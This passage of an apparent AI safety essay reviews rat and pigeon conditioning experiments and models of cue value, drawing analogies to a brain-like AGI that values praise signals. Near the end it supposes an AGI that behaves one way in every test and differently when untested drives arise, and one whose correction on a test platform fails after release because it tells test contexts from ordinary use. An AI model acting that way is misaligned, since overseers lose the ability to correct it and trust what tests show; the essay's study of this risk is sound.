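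Over 100 choices, the informative key produces food 20 times and the other key 50 times. The pigeons strongly preferred the informative key, even though a pigeon that always picks it gets 60% less food than it could have had. The signals cause this preference, because pigeons choose the 50% key when the colours on the 20% key don't indicate whether food is coming. The birds can't use the information, since nothing they do after the choice affects the food.

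TD learning predicts the opposite preference. If we ignore the discount for delay, the informative key is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, and the other key is worth 0.5. The birds' preference has at least three possible explanations.

Pigeons might judge a key by its best signal and neglect how often that signal appears. They would then be comparing a colour that is always followed by food with one that is followed by food half the time. In support of this, Stagner, Laude and Zentall (2012) found that the preference didn't depend on how often the good colour appeared.

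The attraction might instead come from the pleasant surprise of seeing the good colour. A bird that expects 0.2 and sees that colour has a prediction error of +0.8, while the colours on the other key never cause one. The bad colour should cancel this advantage, because it produces an error of −0.2 four times as often. The explanation therefore works only if bad news has less effect than good news. Laude, Stagner and Zentall (2014) found some evidence that this becomes true with training, as the bad colour suppressed pecking early on but much less later.

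*Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015) suggests that the preference comes from a foraging rule that is sensible in the wild. A wild bird that learns there is no food in a place can leave, so it loses no time waiting there. If we leave out the time after the bad colour, the informative key yields 20 meals in 200 seconds, or one every 10 seconds, while the other key yields 50 meals in 1,000 seconds, or one every 20. In the laboratory the bird has to sit through the wait, so the same rule leads it to choose the key that yields less food.

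PVLV doesn't choose between keys, but we can derive a prediction by assuming that a dopamine burst straight after a peck strengthens that peck. At first the keys have no value. Pecking the informative key then leads to a burst of 1 on a fifth of trials, an average of 0.2, while pecking the other key leads to a burst of 0.5 every time, so the model predicts a preference for the key that gives more food. Later, the keys may acquire values of 0.2 and 0.5, since the 2020 version can learn from chains of cues. The good colour then causes a burst of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 on a fifth of trials, an average of 0.16, and the colours on the other key cause none. In TD learning the bad colour would cancel the 0.16, but it remains in PVLV because a fall in value causes no dopamine pause in the model's amygdala pathway.

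PVLV could therefore produce the pigeons' choice late in training, but it does not clearly predict it. The model gives this result only if the keys gain value of their own and the bad colour does not cause a pause through the habenula.

Rats usually choose the option with more food when the signals are lights, but Chow, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Suboptimal choice in rats*, found that rats chose the option with less food, as pigeons do, when the signals were levers. Levers are also the cues that sign-trackers find most attractive. An AGI with the same bias might choose projects that occasionally earn a clear green tick over projects that earn more praise but give no sign beforehand that it is coming.

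### Dopamine without a reward

In all of these experiments the cue had come before a real reward, so the animal could have learned several things about it. Researchers have therefore asked whether dopamine is enough to create a conditioned reinforcer. Steinberg's blocking experiment can't answer this. Sharpe and Schoenbaum point out in *Evaluation of the hypothesis that phasic dopamine constitutes a cached-value signal* that rats that look for sugar water during a light may have attached value to the light or may have learned only that sugar water follows it.

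Saunders, Richard and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine neurons create Pavlovian conditioned stimuli with circuit-defined motivational properties*, paired a cue with direct activation of rats' dopamine neurons instead of food. They presented a light and a tone together for seven seconds and activated the neurons with a laser from the third second. Each rat had 25 pairings in each of 12 sessions. The rats began to move as soon as the cue appeared, before the laser came on, but rats that received the cue and the laser at separate times did not.

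In a related group, the researchers recorded from the dopamine neurons while stimulating them. The cue alone came to trigger a burst of activity, and when the researchers left out the laser, activity dipped at the moment the laser was due. These are the two classic signs of a prediction error, though no outside reward was ever present.

The cue's effect on behaviour depended on which neurons the laser had activated. The ventral tegmental area (VTA) and the substantia nigra are neighbouring groups of dopamine neurons. In further experiments, the researchers stimulated only the neurons that project to a particular part of the striatum.

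| Neurons stimulated | Movement at the cue | Approach to the cue | Pressing a lever for the cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Substantia nigra | Yes, and faster | No | No |
| VTA to accumbens core | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| VTA to accumbens shell | No | No | No |
| Substantia nigra to dorsal striatum | Yes, mostly turning in circles | No | No |

All of these groups poked a port at similar rates when a poke produced the stimulation itself. A reward can thus reinforce behaviour without making the cue that predicts it reinforcing. In rats, at least, no single dopamine signal makes every cue reinforcing.

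The lever test has a flaw. The levers were below the cue lights, so a rat attracted to the light would have stayed close to the lever and might have pressed it more for that reason. A lever on the opposite wall would have separated working for the cue from being near it.

Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, obtained the opposite result. They delivered the stimulation at the start of the second of two events, when a prediction error would naturally occur. In the simplest of their three experiments, rats heard sound A followed by sound B 12 times, and the laser came on for one second as B began. B later predicted food. If dopamine passes value to whatever came before it, A should have become a conditioned reinforcer. The stimulated rats did not press a lever for A any more than control rats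 did, although both groups pressed for B.

Twelve pairings may be too few. If each pairing closed 2% of the gap between A's value and its final level, A would have reached only 22% of that level. But another experiment used 280 pairings, which at the same rate would bring the cue above 99% of its final level. Again, the stimulated rats worked no harder for the cue than the controls did. That experiment had only six rats in each group, so it could have missed a small effect.

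The laser did affect learning. In the remaining experiment, it helped rats learn a link between two cues that blocking would otherwise have prevented. In the experiment with 280 pairings, it helped them learn that a cue's meaning depended on what came before it. In the experiment with A and B, stimulated rats went to the food port less during A. Sharpe and colleagues attribute this to overlearning, because very long training on such pairs has the same effect, but the drop alone could equally mean that the laser had disrupted learning.

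### Why the two experiments disagree

The procedures differed in many ways at once.

| | Saunders and colleagues | Sharpe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Delay from start of cue to stimulation | 2 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Was the tested cue on during stimulation? | Yes | No, it had just ended |
| Stimulation per pairing | 5 seconds | 1 second |
| Number of pairings | 300 | 8, 12 or 280 |
| Total stimulation | 1,500 seconds | 8, 12 or 280 seconds |
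| Other events | None | A second cue, and food in one experiment |

The delay between cue and stimulation could explain much of this. If value keeps 90% of its size for each second of delay, a cue that starts two seconds before the stimulation has 81% of the stimulation's value, and one that starts ten seconds before has 35%. If value keeps only 53% per second, as Campbell estimated, the figures are 28% and less than 1%. But Sharpe's rats readily pressed for a ten-second sound that had come before food, so discounting can't be that steep for every reward.

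Overlap between cue and laser also doesn't fully explain the results. In the experiment with 280 pairings, the laser came on at the start of two sounds, 140 times each, yet the stimulated rats worked no harder for those sounds than control rats did.

The length of the stimulation seems more important. Saunders and colleagues chose five seconds because the dopamine neurons of rats drinking sugar water were active for about that long, but a natural prediction error lasts well under a second. In the TD equation, the long stimulation may have acted like r, a reward for the cue to predict, and the short one more like δ, a signal to learn about whatever had just happened. Sharpe and colleagues see the two results as complementary. Saunders and colleagues also tried one-second stimulation in five rats and found that the cue still made them move, but did not report whether these rats would work for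 the cue.

Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons depend on stimulation frequency*, found that the effect of stimulation also depends on the pulse rate. At 20 pulses a second, rats would press a lever for one second of stimulation when each press produced it, but largely gave up when it took five or ten presses. At 50 pulses a second, which is faster than these neurons normally fire, they worked as hard as they did for food. A cue for the faster stimulation also made rats press the lever that had earned it, while a cue for the slower stimulation had no effect on pressing. Pulse rate can't explain the disagreement, because Saunders and Sharpe both used 20 pulses a second. But these results suggest that some experiments in which animals work hard for dopamine have used an unnaturally strong signal.

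Wolff and Saunders (2024) found in *Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement* that rats will stimulate their own dopamine neurons without a cue, but do so far more when a cue accompanies the stimulation.

Sharpe's result is easier to explain with PVLV than Saunders's. In the model's amygdala, dopamine has no effect on silent neurons. Without food, the food neurons stay silent, so the cue should gain no value however much dopamine the laser releases. The cues in Saunders's experiment did gain value, so either the laser activated reward neurons indirectly or rats have a way of learning that the model lacks. An AGI built strictly on PVLV would have some protection against this kind of learning, because a stray dopamine signal could not turn a tick into something to work for when no drive had been satisfied.

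### Signposts to food

Some researchers deny that cues carry value at all and hold that only primary rewards reinforce behaviour. On their account, a cue is a signpost from which the animal learns where or when food is likely, and the animal then does whatever seems to lead to food.

In *Do Conditional Reinforcers Count?*, Michael Davison and William Baum (2006) tested whether a signal paired with food reinforces behaviour on its own. Pigeons pecked at two keys, each of which sometimes produced food and sometimes only a signal. If the signal were a reinforcer, a bird should return to the key that had just produced it. The birds instead went to whichever key the signal indicated was more likely to produce food, even when the other key had produced the signal. A signal that had never accompanied food had much the same effect, provided it gave the same information.

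Animals that get more food for an action are harder to distract from it. *Conditioned Reinforcement and Response Strength* (Shahan, 2010) found little sign that getting more food signals has the same effect, although it should if the signals worked as small rewards.

The signpost account also fits well with the long persistence described above. Wolfe's chips did lead to grapes, and Zimmerman's rats had little evidence that the water had stopped. In second-order schedules, the pigeon can learn from the flash that it has finished another part of the task, and Alan Stubbs (1971) found that flashes that never came with food often maintained similar patterns of pecking. In the new-response test, the lever has reliably predicted food for days, and a rat needs time to discover that it no longer does. The account also needs fewer assumptions, since every theory already includes the idea that animals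 learn what predicts food.

The idea that cues reinforce behaviour only by signalling food has trouble explaining why cues that predict food equally well don't always reinforce equally well. Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, taught rats that one neutral cue led to another, and only then paired the second cue with food. These rats go to the food port when they notice the first cue, so they treat it as a sign of food, but they wouldn't press a lever to produce it. They did press for a cue that had been paired with an already valued cue, although that cue had never come directly before food either.

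Saunders's experiment provides a similar comparison. Cues for VTA and nigra stimulation were equally reliable, and rats worked equally hard for both kinds of stimulation, but they pressed a lever only for the VTA cue. The position of the levers leaves some doubt about the VTA result. Goal-trackers also work less for the lever than sign-trackers do, though the lever predicts food equally well for both. A defender of signposts could reply that the rats differ in how well they learn or use the sign. That reply would be harder to make about the 2017 experiment, where the same procedure showed that rats would work for other cues.

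The 2017 experiment also poses a problem for the theory that dopamine bursts reinforce actions. Sharpe and Schoenbaum describe recordings in which dopamine neurons fired at a preconditioned cue. If any burst strengthens the action before it, rats should have learned to press for such a cue, but they did not. The bursts may have been too small, or they may have reached the wrong part of the striatum, which would be consistent with Saunders's results with the accumbens shell. In either case, builders who monitored an AGI's dopamine signal could not assume that the system would work to obtain every cue that triggered the signal.

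Davison and Baum's result shows that information can override whatever value a signal has, at least when the animal can use the information to find more food. The results from rats show that information alone isn't always enough to make an animal work. An AGI could produce ticks both for the information they carry and for the value stored in them. The two motives would lead to the same behaviour as long as praise followed, but if praise lost its appeal, only the stored value could keep the AGI working.

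## When the reward loses its value

Researchers can test whether an animal works for a cue or for the food behind it by making the food unappealing. *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation of the unconditioned stimulus* (Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues, 2005) reports such a test in rats. As Rigoli describes the experiment, the rats first learned that a cue came before sugar water. The researchers then gave them sugar water together with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, so they no longer had a reason to want the sugar water. The rats got a lever only after this, and they still pressed it, even though it produced the cue but no sugar water.

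The rats can't have been pressing out of a habit formed by working for sugar water, because they first pressed for the cue after the sugar water had been spoiled. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become an end in itself, although a cached value could have strengthened the pressing without any planning. Either way, at least some of the cue's value no longer depended on the rats wanting the sugar water.

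### General value and specific value

An animal might value a cue as a general sign that something good is coming, or because the cue brings a particular food to mind. Burke, Franz and colleagues trained rats in ways meant to separate these two possibilities (*Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, 2007).

To study general value, the researchers taught 11 rats that a 30-second cue came before three flavoured sugar pellets. Some of the rats then ate these pellets in their home cages for ten minutes and received a lithium chloride injection straight afterwards. The others had the same injections but ate the pellets on different days. After two or three sessions, the first group had stopped eating the pellets. The researchers then removed the food cup from the test chamber and gave the rats a lever and a chain. One device produced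 the food cue for one second, and the other produced a control cue.

The rats responded more for the food cue (p = 0.043), and spoiling the pellets made no detectable difference (p > 0.62). But with only five or six rats in a group, the experiment could have missed a large difference. The published statistics also imply about 30 separate scores, while 11 rats with two responses each would normally provide 22, so the preference for the food cue may be less certain than the p-value suggests.

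Burke and colleagues used a form of blocking, with two flavours that rats liked equally, to create a cue that mainly signalled which food was coming. Suppose the flavours are banana and grape.

| Stage | Cue | Food |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Banana |
| 1 | B | Grape |
| 2 | A and X together | Banana |
| 2 | B and Y together | Banana |

A already predicts everything about the banana pellets, so the rats should learn nothing about X. B predicts food that is equally good but tastes different, so Y should gain little general value but come to signal banana pellets. The five rats worked for Y about as much as for a normally trained cue, so Burke and colleagues concluded that a cue can become reinforcing through either its general value or the specific food it predicts.

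They didn't spoil the banana pellets for these five rats, so we don't know whether Y would have lost its appeal. Y may also have had more value than they intended, because in the PVLV model an unexpected flavour triggers dopamine even when it is no better than the expected one.

Burke and colleagues also found that conditioned reinforcement was abolished by damage to the basolateral amygdala, the region where the PVLV model locates the linking of cues to rewards. A 2008 follow-up, which Rigoli cites in support of Parkinson's result, found a narrower role for the orbitofrontal cortex. Rats needed the orbitofrontal cortex in order to work for a cue that brought a specific food to mind, but not for a cue that had only general value.

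Burke's devaluation experiment suggests that a cue's value can outlast the appeal of one reward, but it didn't test whether that value can outlast the drive. The researchers kept the rats hungry during testing, so although one flavour of pellet had become repulsive, the rats would have welcomed other food, and a general sign of food was still worth something to them. Similarly, a brain-like AGI might stop wanting praise from a user who praised everything, yet still want praise from others and continue to seek green ticks.

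### Sign-tracking after the food is spoiled

Experiments on sign-tracking have given conflicting results. Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, trained rats with a lever and sucrose, then paired sucrose with illness while the lever was absent. Sign-tracking increased afterwards. *Increased Goal Tracking in Adolescent Rats Is Goal-Directed and Not Habit-Like* reports that devaluation similarly reduced goal-tracking but not sign-tracking in adult rats.

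Kaveri and Nakahara's formula for the choice between lever and cup could explain the increase if illness reduces the value of the remembered food (Vg) to zero but leaves the value of the lever itself (Vs) unchanged.

| Rat | Vs | Vg before | Approach to lever before | Approach to lever after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-tracker | 0.7 | 0.2 | 92% | 97% |
| Goal-tracker | 0.2 | 0.7 | 8% | 73% |

Sign-tracking rises because the memory of food no longer draws the rat to the cup. The formula overstates the change in the goal-tracker, since a real rat can also ignore both the lever and the cup. In the study of adolescent rats, the goal-trackers' scores shifted towards sign-tracking after devaluation, but they would have shifted the same way if the rats had only stopped visiting the cup.

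Nasser and colleagues (2015), in *Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency*, tested rats' flexibility before any of them had seen the lever. The rats learned that a light came before food, and then that the food made them ill. When the light came on again, rats that later became sign-trackers kept going to the food cup as before, while the others went less. Both groups had learned equally well that the light meant food and that the food meant illness, so the future sign-trackers apparently failed to combine the two facts. The overall effect of devaluation was only marginally significant. Because the rats were approaching a food cup, the result suggests that the inflexibility is a trait of the animal and isn't confined to approaching levers.

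Derman and colleagues (2018) and Amaya and colleagues (2020), however, found that devaluation can reduce sign-tracking. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking vs. goal-tracking behaviour* points out that Derman's experiment had no goal-trackers for comparison, so it can't show which behaviour is more sensitive to devaluation. In Amaya's experiment, sign-tracking fell when the devaluation happened in the test chamber but not when it happened elsewhere.

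*Excitatory and Inhibitory Signaling in the Nucleus Accumbens Encode Different Aspects of a Pavlovian Cue in Sign Tracking and Goal Tracking Rats* reports that pairing the reward with illness four or five times in the test chamber greatly reduced both sign-tracking and goal-tracking. According to the same paper, weaker treatments, such as inducing illness in a different place or letting rats eat their fill of the food, also reduce goal-tracking. Most of the conflict between findings may therefore come from differences in how thoroughly, and where, researchers devalued the food. Devaluation seems to reduce sign-tracking too, but less easily than goal-tracking.

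At least two things could explain why it matters where the rat becomes ill. A rat that became ill in its home cage may have learned that the food is bad there, while the lever still reminds it of good food in the chamber. Alternatively, becoming ill in the chamber may make the whole chamber unpleasant, so the rat does less of everything there. A second lever that predicts a different, unspoiled food could separate these explanations, because a rat that finds the whole chamber unpleasant should avoid both levers. Burke's rats became ill in their home cages, so they might also have persisted less if they had become ill in the chamber.

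Peter Holland found that, unlike many lever-pressing habits, rats' responses to a food signal were still sensitive to devaluation of the food after extended training. An AGI's attraction to a tick may likewise still depend on the value of praise, even after the two have occurred together thousands of times.

### A cue for salt

Whereas these experiments all made a good reward worse, Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, improved a bad outcome and tested whether rats would respond differently to its cue before they had tasted the improved outcome.

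Researchers fitted 12 rats with small tubes that delivered liquid straight into the mouth. One lever appeared with a distinctive sound before a squirt of 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever, on the opposite wall, appeared with a different sound before a squirt of sugar water. A third lever predicted nothing. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall when it appeared.

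After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that cause the body to react as if it is short of sodium. The rats had never been in this state. The next day, the rats saw the levers again but received no liquid. When the salt lever first appeared, they approached it and within a few seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made all levers more attractive or the rats more active.

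When the rats tasted the salt solution later that day, they responded mostly with the tongue movements and paw licking that rats show for pleasant tastes, which confirmed that the drugs had changed how salt tasted to them. They also drank nearly eight times their usual amount of a weaker salt solution overnight. But the important change came before this tasting, when the rats had only ever found the 9% solution unpleasant.

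The lever became partly repulsive again after the rats' sodium levels recovered, although they hadn't had another taste of the 9% solution. This is weaker evidence than the first change, because the rats could drink the more dilute solution during their recovery and might have learned that salt was losing its appeal. The first change occurred in both sign-trackers and goal-trackers, but the researchers had classified only nine of the 12 rats, so they could have missed a moderate difference between the groups. Experience with the sugar lever might also have made the rats readier to approach a lever.

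In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that neurons produce after strong activity. Salt deficiency and the salt lever together increased Fos in several reward regions, including the nucleus accumbens and the ventral tegmental area, generally by more than the deficiency alone. The groups were small, and the increase in the orbitofrontal cortex was not statistically reliable.

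### Why a cached value is not enough

If the salt solution was worth −1 during training, the lever's cached value was close to −1 when the rats became salt-deficient. Nothing changed that value before the lever first reappeared, so a rat guided only by cached value should have avoided it.

The researchers presented the lever ten times without salt, so R was 0. With a learning rate of 0.2, the Rescorla-Wagner rule would raise the lever's value from −1 to about −0.11 over those trials, and further trials without salt would never make it positive. Even if the rats had tasted salt each time and it was now worth +1, the value would have risen to −0.6, −0.28 and −0.02 after the first three tastes and become positive only after the fourth.

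Adjusting the cached value for the animal's current need is an old idea. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* recounts Frederick Toates's suggestion in the 1980s that a cue's power to motivate depends on the animal's internal state, much as the pleasure of food depends on hunger. But multiplying a cached value of −1 by a stronger drive only makes it more negative.

Robinson and Berridge therefore use a model from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, in which the current state can change the sign of a value. If we leave out the value of later events, the rule is

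pull of the cue = r + log κ

Here r is the cue's learned value and κ represents the animal's current state. If the state is the same as during training, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the pull equals the learned value. If salt deficiency raises κ to 7.4, the natural logarithm log κ is about 2, so the salt lever's pull rises from −1 to +1.

This works for the salt lever, but applying the same κ to every cue would also raise the third lever from 0 to 2. The real rats kept ignoring that lever, so the change must apply only to cues for salt, and the brain must have a record of which cues those are. Robinson and Berridge accept this, and propose that the lever brings back a memory of the salty taste, which the brain then values according to the animal's present state. A single cached number can't do this because it doesn't record what the lever predicts.

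There is also evidence that dopamine responses to a cue can change before an animal experiences the cue and its reward together again. Sharpe and Schoenbaum describe an experiment in which Papageorgiou and colleagues (2016) trained rats to press two levers for different rewards, then let them have as much as they wanted of one. When the lever for that reward next appeared, the dopamine response reflected the reward's lower value before the rats had earned it again. The response to the other lever increased. The dopamine response to a cue can therefore depend on which reward the cue predicts and how much the animal currently wants it.

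Actions may be slower to change than approach. Robinson and Berridge cite experiments in which rats that were salt-deficient for the first time did not pursue an action that would get them salt until they had tasted salt in that state. Similarly, Balleine's rats had to taste food on a full stomach before they stopped pressing for it. But the evidence is mixed. Robinson and Berridge also cite an experiment in which salt deficiency increased pressing on a lever that rats associated with salt, and *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* describes such increases even in rats that had never been deficient before. If actions do change more slowly, an AGI with a similar design could be drawn to a cue before its planner had learned that the outcome was worth pursuing.

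### Byrnes on what the genome can build in

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AGI, treats the salt experiment as a clue to how designers could give an AGI goals. A rat that has never been short of salt can't have learned from experience that salt is good during a shortage. Yet its genes somehow lead it to seek salt when it needs it, using a lever that no ancestor encountered.

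Byrnes divides the brain into a learner and a steering system. The learner, mainly the neocortex, builds a model of the world and uses it to make plans. The steering system, which includes the brainstem and hypothalamus, evaluates what the learner comes up with. In his example, someone thinks of eating a carrot from the fridge. The steering system registers that carrots are sweet and that the body is low in sugar, rates the idea accordingly, and releases dopamine to reinforce appealing thoughts. On this view, the lever makes the rat think of salt, and its steering system rates that thought highly because the body needs sodium.

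Byrnes thinks the programmers of a brain-like AGI would be in the same position as the genome. They would write the steering system without knowing in advance how the learner would represent salt or anything else, because the learner would form its own concepts. The difficulty is connecting the steering system to those concepts. A rat's brain can use the salty taste to identify which of its learned patterns predict salt.

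Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, objected to the suggestion that evolution had installed its goal. Evolution selected rats for reproductive success, but rats have no concept of it. They ended up with complicated machinery that makes them want salt, among many other things. Byrnes replied that he was comparing programmers to the genome that builds the steering system, not to the evolutionary search that produced the genome. He expects programmers to write the learning algorithm directly.

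Byrnes's distinction answers the objection as far as the mechanism is concerned. The experiment shows that a fixed circuit can redirect behaviour towards a learned cue when a need arises for the first time, but it doesn't show that designers could do the same for any goal they chose. Salt has a distinctive taste and the body can detect a shortage of sodium, while a goal such as honesty has no obvious equivalent of either. A green tick would be an easier case, because the designers could give the system a reliable signal of praise and a setting for how strongly praise currently motivates it.

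### Three ways to store a cue's value

The simplest design stores one number for each cue. It can explain why a cue keeps its value after the food is spoiled, since the number doesn't change until the cue appears again. It can't explain the first response to the salt lever, or why filling up on one food lowers the dopamine response to that food's cue but not to another's.

PVLV stores a cue's value separately for each kind of reward, but the 2020 model does not include drive strength. A designer could add satiety by reducing the activity of the food neurons when the animal is full.

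Explaining the salt experiment would require a larger change to PVLV. During training the solution was disgusting, so PVLV would link the lever to neurons that represent a punishment. If salt deficiency silenced those neurons, the lever would become neutral, but the rats found it attractive. The lever would need a link to neurons that represent saltiness whether it is good or bad, and the drive would then determine its value. The model would therefore have to separate what an outcome is from how good it is, as well as separating rewards from one another.

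The MOTIVATOR model in *Dopaminergic and Non-Dopaminergic Value Systems in Conditioning and Outcome-Specific Revaluation* (Dranias, Grossberg and Bullock, 2007) includes drives. Some cells in the model's hypothalamus respond to the body's levels of sugar, salt, fat and amino acids, and others respond to the matching tastes. The hypothalamus combines these signals and sends the result to the amygdala, which learns to link it with cues. When a cue appears later, the amygdala and hypothalamus together calculate the predicted food's value in the animal's current state. The amygdala passes this value to the orbitofrontal cortex, where it guides the choice between objects.

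In MOTIVATOR, if the simulated animal eats its fill of one food, the cue for that food loses value without any new pairings of cue and food. Separately, dopamine signals can change the animal's preferences by training new associations. This part of the model resembles PVLV, with the ventral striatum cancelling the dopamine burst when an expected reward arrives. The model can therefore respond immediately to a change in need, and learn more slowly when a cue starts to predict something else.

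| Change before the test | One number per cue | PVLV, 2020 version | MOTIVATOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal eats its fill of one food | No immediate change | No immediate change | Cue for that food loses value |
| Illness spoils one food | No immediate change | No immediate change | Depends on how illness affects the food's value |
| Animal lacks salt for the first time | Salt cue still repels | Salt cue still repels | Salt cue could become attractive |

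Dranias and colleagues simulated satiety for particular foods, not the salt experiment, which came later, so the last entry is an inference. The inference also depends on what the model would learn in training. Its hypothalamus represents a taste together with the body's need for it, so an animal with plenty of salt might form only a weak link between the lever and salt. The model would then have little value to increase when the salt deficiency began.

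Illness, unlike satiety, leaves the body's need for sugar in place, so MOTIVATOR could treat a spoiled food as less valuable only if it received some other signal that the food was now bad. But if it always calculated a cue's value from the food's current value, that signal should also have stopped the rats in Parkinson's experiment from working for the cue. They kept working, so rats probably have some stored general value as well as a way of calculating value from their present needs.

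### How closely value follows the drive

For the first half of premise 3, this means that a cue can keep some of its value, but usually not all, when its reward stops mattering. The best evidence that value persists comes from rats that learned a new action to earn a cue after the food had been paired with illness. Those experiments are weaker evidence about what happens when the drive itself is satisfied. Satiety can reduce both goal-tracking and the dopamine response to a cue, and salt deficiency can immediately reverse a cue's effect.

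In a brain-like AGI designed like MOTIVATOR, turning down the desire for praise could immediately make ticks less attractive, but only to the extent that the system could trace their value back to praise. If ticks had also come before successful tasks, access to new tools and other rewards, they might keep a general value that didn't depend on any single drive.

Tying cues closely to drives also creates a risk. The rats avoided the salt lever throughout training, then rushed to it the first time their need for salt was high. An AGI could likewise ignore or avoid something in every test, then start to pursue it when one of its drives reached a level its builders had never tested.

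## When the reward stops coming

Premise 3 must also hold in extinction experiments, where the animal is just as hungry and the lever still extends on schedule, but no food follows. If a learned goal disappeared after a few unrewarded trials, it would be a minor concern in an AGI, because ordinary experience would soon correct it.

Simple error-driven learning predicts such a correction. When no pellet comes, R is 0, and the Rescorla-Wagner rule reduces to V ← (1 − α)V. Each unrewarded presentation removes the same share of whatever value is left, so after n presentations the lever is worth

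V(1 − α)^n

If V starts at 1 and α is 0.1, V falls below 0.5 after seven presentations, to about 0.12 (0.9^20) after 20, and below 0.01 after 44.

Under this rule, extinction reverses learning, and only the remaining 0.12 distinguishes the lever from one the rat has never seen. If the pellets resumed, the old lever would need six pairings to rise above 0.5 and a new lever would need seven. The 0.12 would also be the same in every room and on every later day.

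### What comes back after extinction

Animals behave quite differently. Ricker and Bouton (1996) counted rats' visits to a food magazine and found that the rats relearned an extinguished cue faster than they had first learned it. Responding can also return by itself after a break (spontaneous recovery). Even a single unexpected delivery of food can restore responding, provided the animal gets the food in the place where it later meets the cue.

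The psychologist Mark Bouton has also shown that the effect of extinction depends heavily on where it happens. An animal that learns about a cue in one room and undergoes extinction in another will usually respond again when it returns to the first room. This is called renewal. It also occurs in a third room that the animal has never visited, so leaving the room where the reward failed to come seems to be enough to bring the response back.

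Renewal has also been found with a liquid reward and another laboratory's methods. In *The effects of compound stimulus extinction and inhibition of noradrenaline reuptake*, rats that had stopped responding for sugar water responded more in the training context than in the extinction context. Rats given atomoxetine, a drug that raises noradrenaline levels, during extinction later responded less than the others in both contexts, but they still responded more in the training context. A treatment can therefore strengthen extinction without removing its dependence on context.

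A cue can also regain its power to energise other behaviour. Campese, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Pavlovian Extinction and Recovery Effects in Aversive Pavlovian to Instrumental Transfer*, measured how much a cue for shock increased rats' efforts to avoid shock. Extinction just before the test reduced this effect. When extinction took place before the rats had learned the avoidance response, the effect could recover with time or after another shock. They add that extinction has failed to reduce the effect in many similar experiments with rewards. A builder who saw an AGI stop looking at green ticks could not conclude that the ticks no longer affected how hard it worked.

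Extinction may still affect the original learning. Mollick and colleagues point out that after very long extinction, relearning can be slower than first learning. But a rule that erases value can't explain why so much of that value returns in a different room.

### How PVLV stores an exception

A missing pellet is hard to learn from because it is only one of countless things not happening at that moment. The rat has to learn about the missing food without also learning about missing water. In the PVLV model, the neurons for missing food, called extinction neurons, therefore learn from a dopamine pause only while the food neurons signal that food is likely.

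The food neurons respond to the lever wherever it appears, but the extinction neurons respond to a cue only in a particular context, because the model gives them a separate input for each combination of cue and context. The rat therefore learns that the lever doesn't bring food in that context, while the link between lever and food stays largely intact.

Some independent evidence supports this arrangement. In studies of fear, Herry and colleagues (2008) found neurons in the basolateral amygdala that became more active as the feared outcome stopped coming. Unlike the neurons that had learned the original fear, these neurons received input from the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in tying extinction to its context. Mollick and colleagues assume that the amygdala handles missing rewards in the same way.

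As a simplification, suppose the lever's link to food keeps a strength of 1, and 20 unrewarded presentations create an exception of 0.88 that applies only in the room where they occurred. The lever's value in any room is the strength of the link minus any exception for that room.

| Training, extinction and test rooms | Value under the simple rule | Value with an exception for one room | Usual behaviour of animals |
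|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, B | 0.12 | 0.12 | Little responding |
| A, B, A | 0.12 | 1 | Responding returns |
| A, B, C | 0.12 | 1 | Responding returns, perhaps less strongly |
| A, A, B | 0.12 | 1 | Responding returns, usually least strongly |

PVLV's simulation of renewal gives the same basic pattern as the third column, with a low response only in the extinction room. This happens because Mollick and colleagues deliberately gave context inputs only to the extinction neurons, a choice they call an oversimplification. To explain why renewal is usually strongest in the original room, they suggest adding a weak, slowly learned link from that room to the food neurons.

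Their simulation also matches the rats during relearning, when the lever's dopamine burst returns faster than it first developed. This happens mainly because they chose a learning rate that makes the connections onto the extinction neurons weaken faster than the original link formed. The result shows that a stored exception can produce fast relearning, but a lower rate would have made relearning slower.

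During extinction, the simulated lever began to cause a slight pause in dopamine firing, although its learned link to food remained. Another group has reported such pauses in some dopamine neurons. Someone monitoring only the dopamine signal could therefore think an extinguished cue was worthless, or even mildly unpleasant.

In PVLV, extinction depends on dopamine pauses, so the model also predicts that silencing the patch neurons that signal when food is due will impair extinction, even if the amygdala is healthy. A rat treated this way should keep responding to the lever long after the feeder has been turned off, and it would be evidence against PVLV if the rat did not.

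In an AGI, context could include the identity of the user, the software it was using, or signs that it was being tested. Suppose its builders noticed that it was too fond of green ticks and used a test platform to show it thousands of ticks without praise. If the AGI stored exceptions as PVLV does, it would lose interest in ticks on that platform but might regain that interest as soon as it was released.

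A more intelligent system might be harder to correct. In a theory by Redish and colleagues (2007), animals that repeatedly don't get an expected reward infer that they are in a new situation and learn about it separately. Mollick and colleagues regard PVLV's context inputs as a neural version of this idea. An AGI that was better than a rat at telling situations apart could limit each correction to fewer situations. Its builders would have to remove the praise in many settings, including ones that the system could not distinguish from ordinary use.

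### Extinction in sign-trackers

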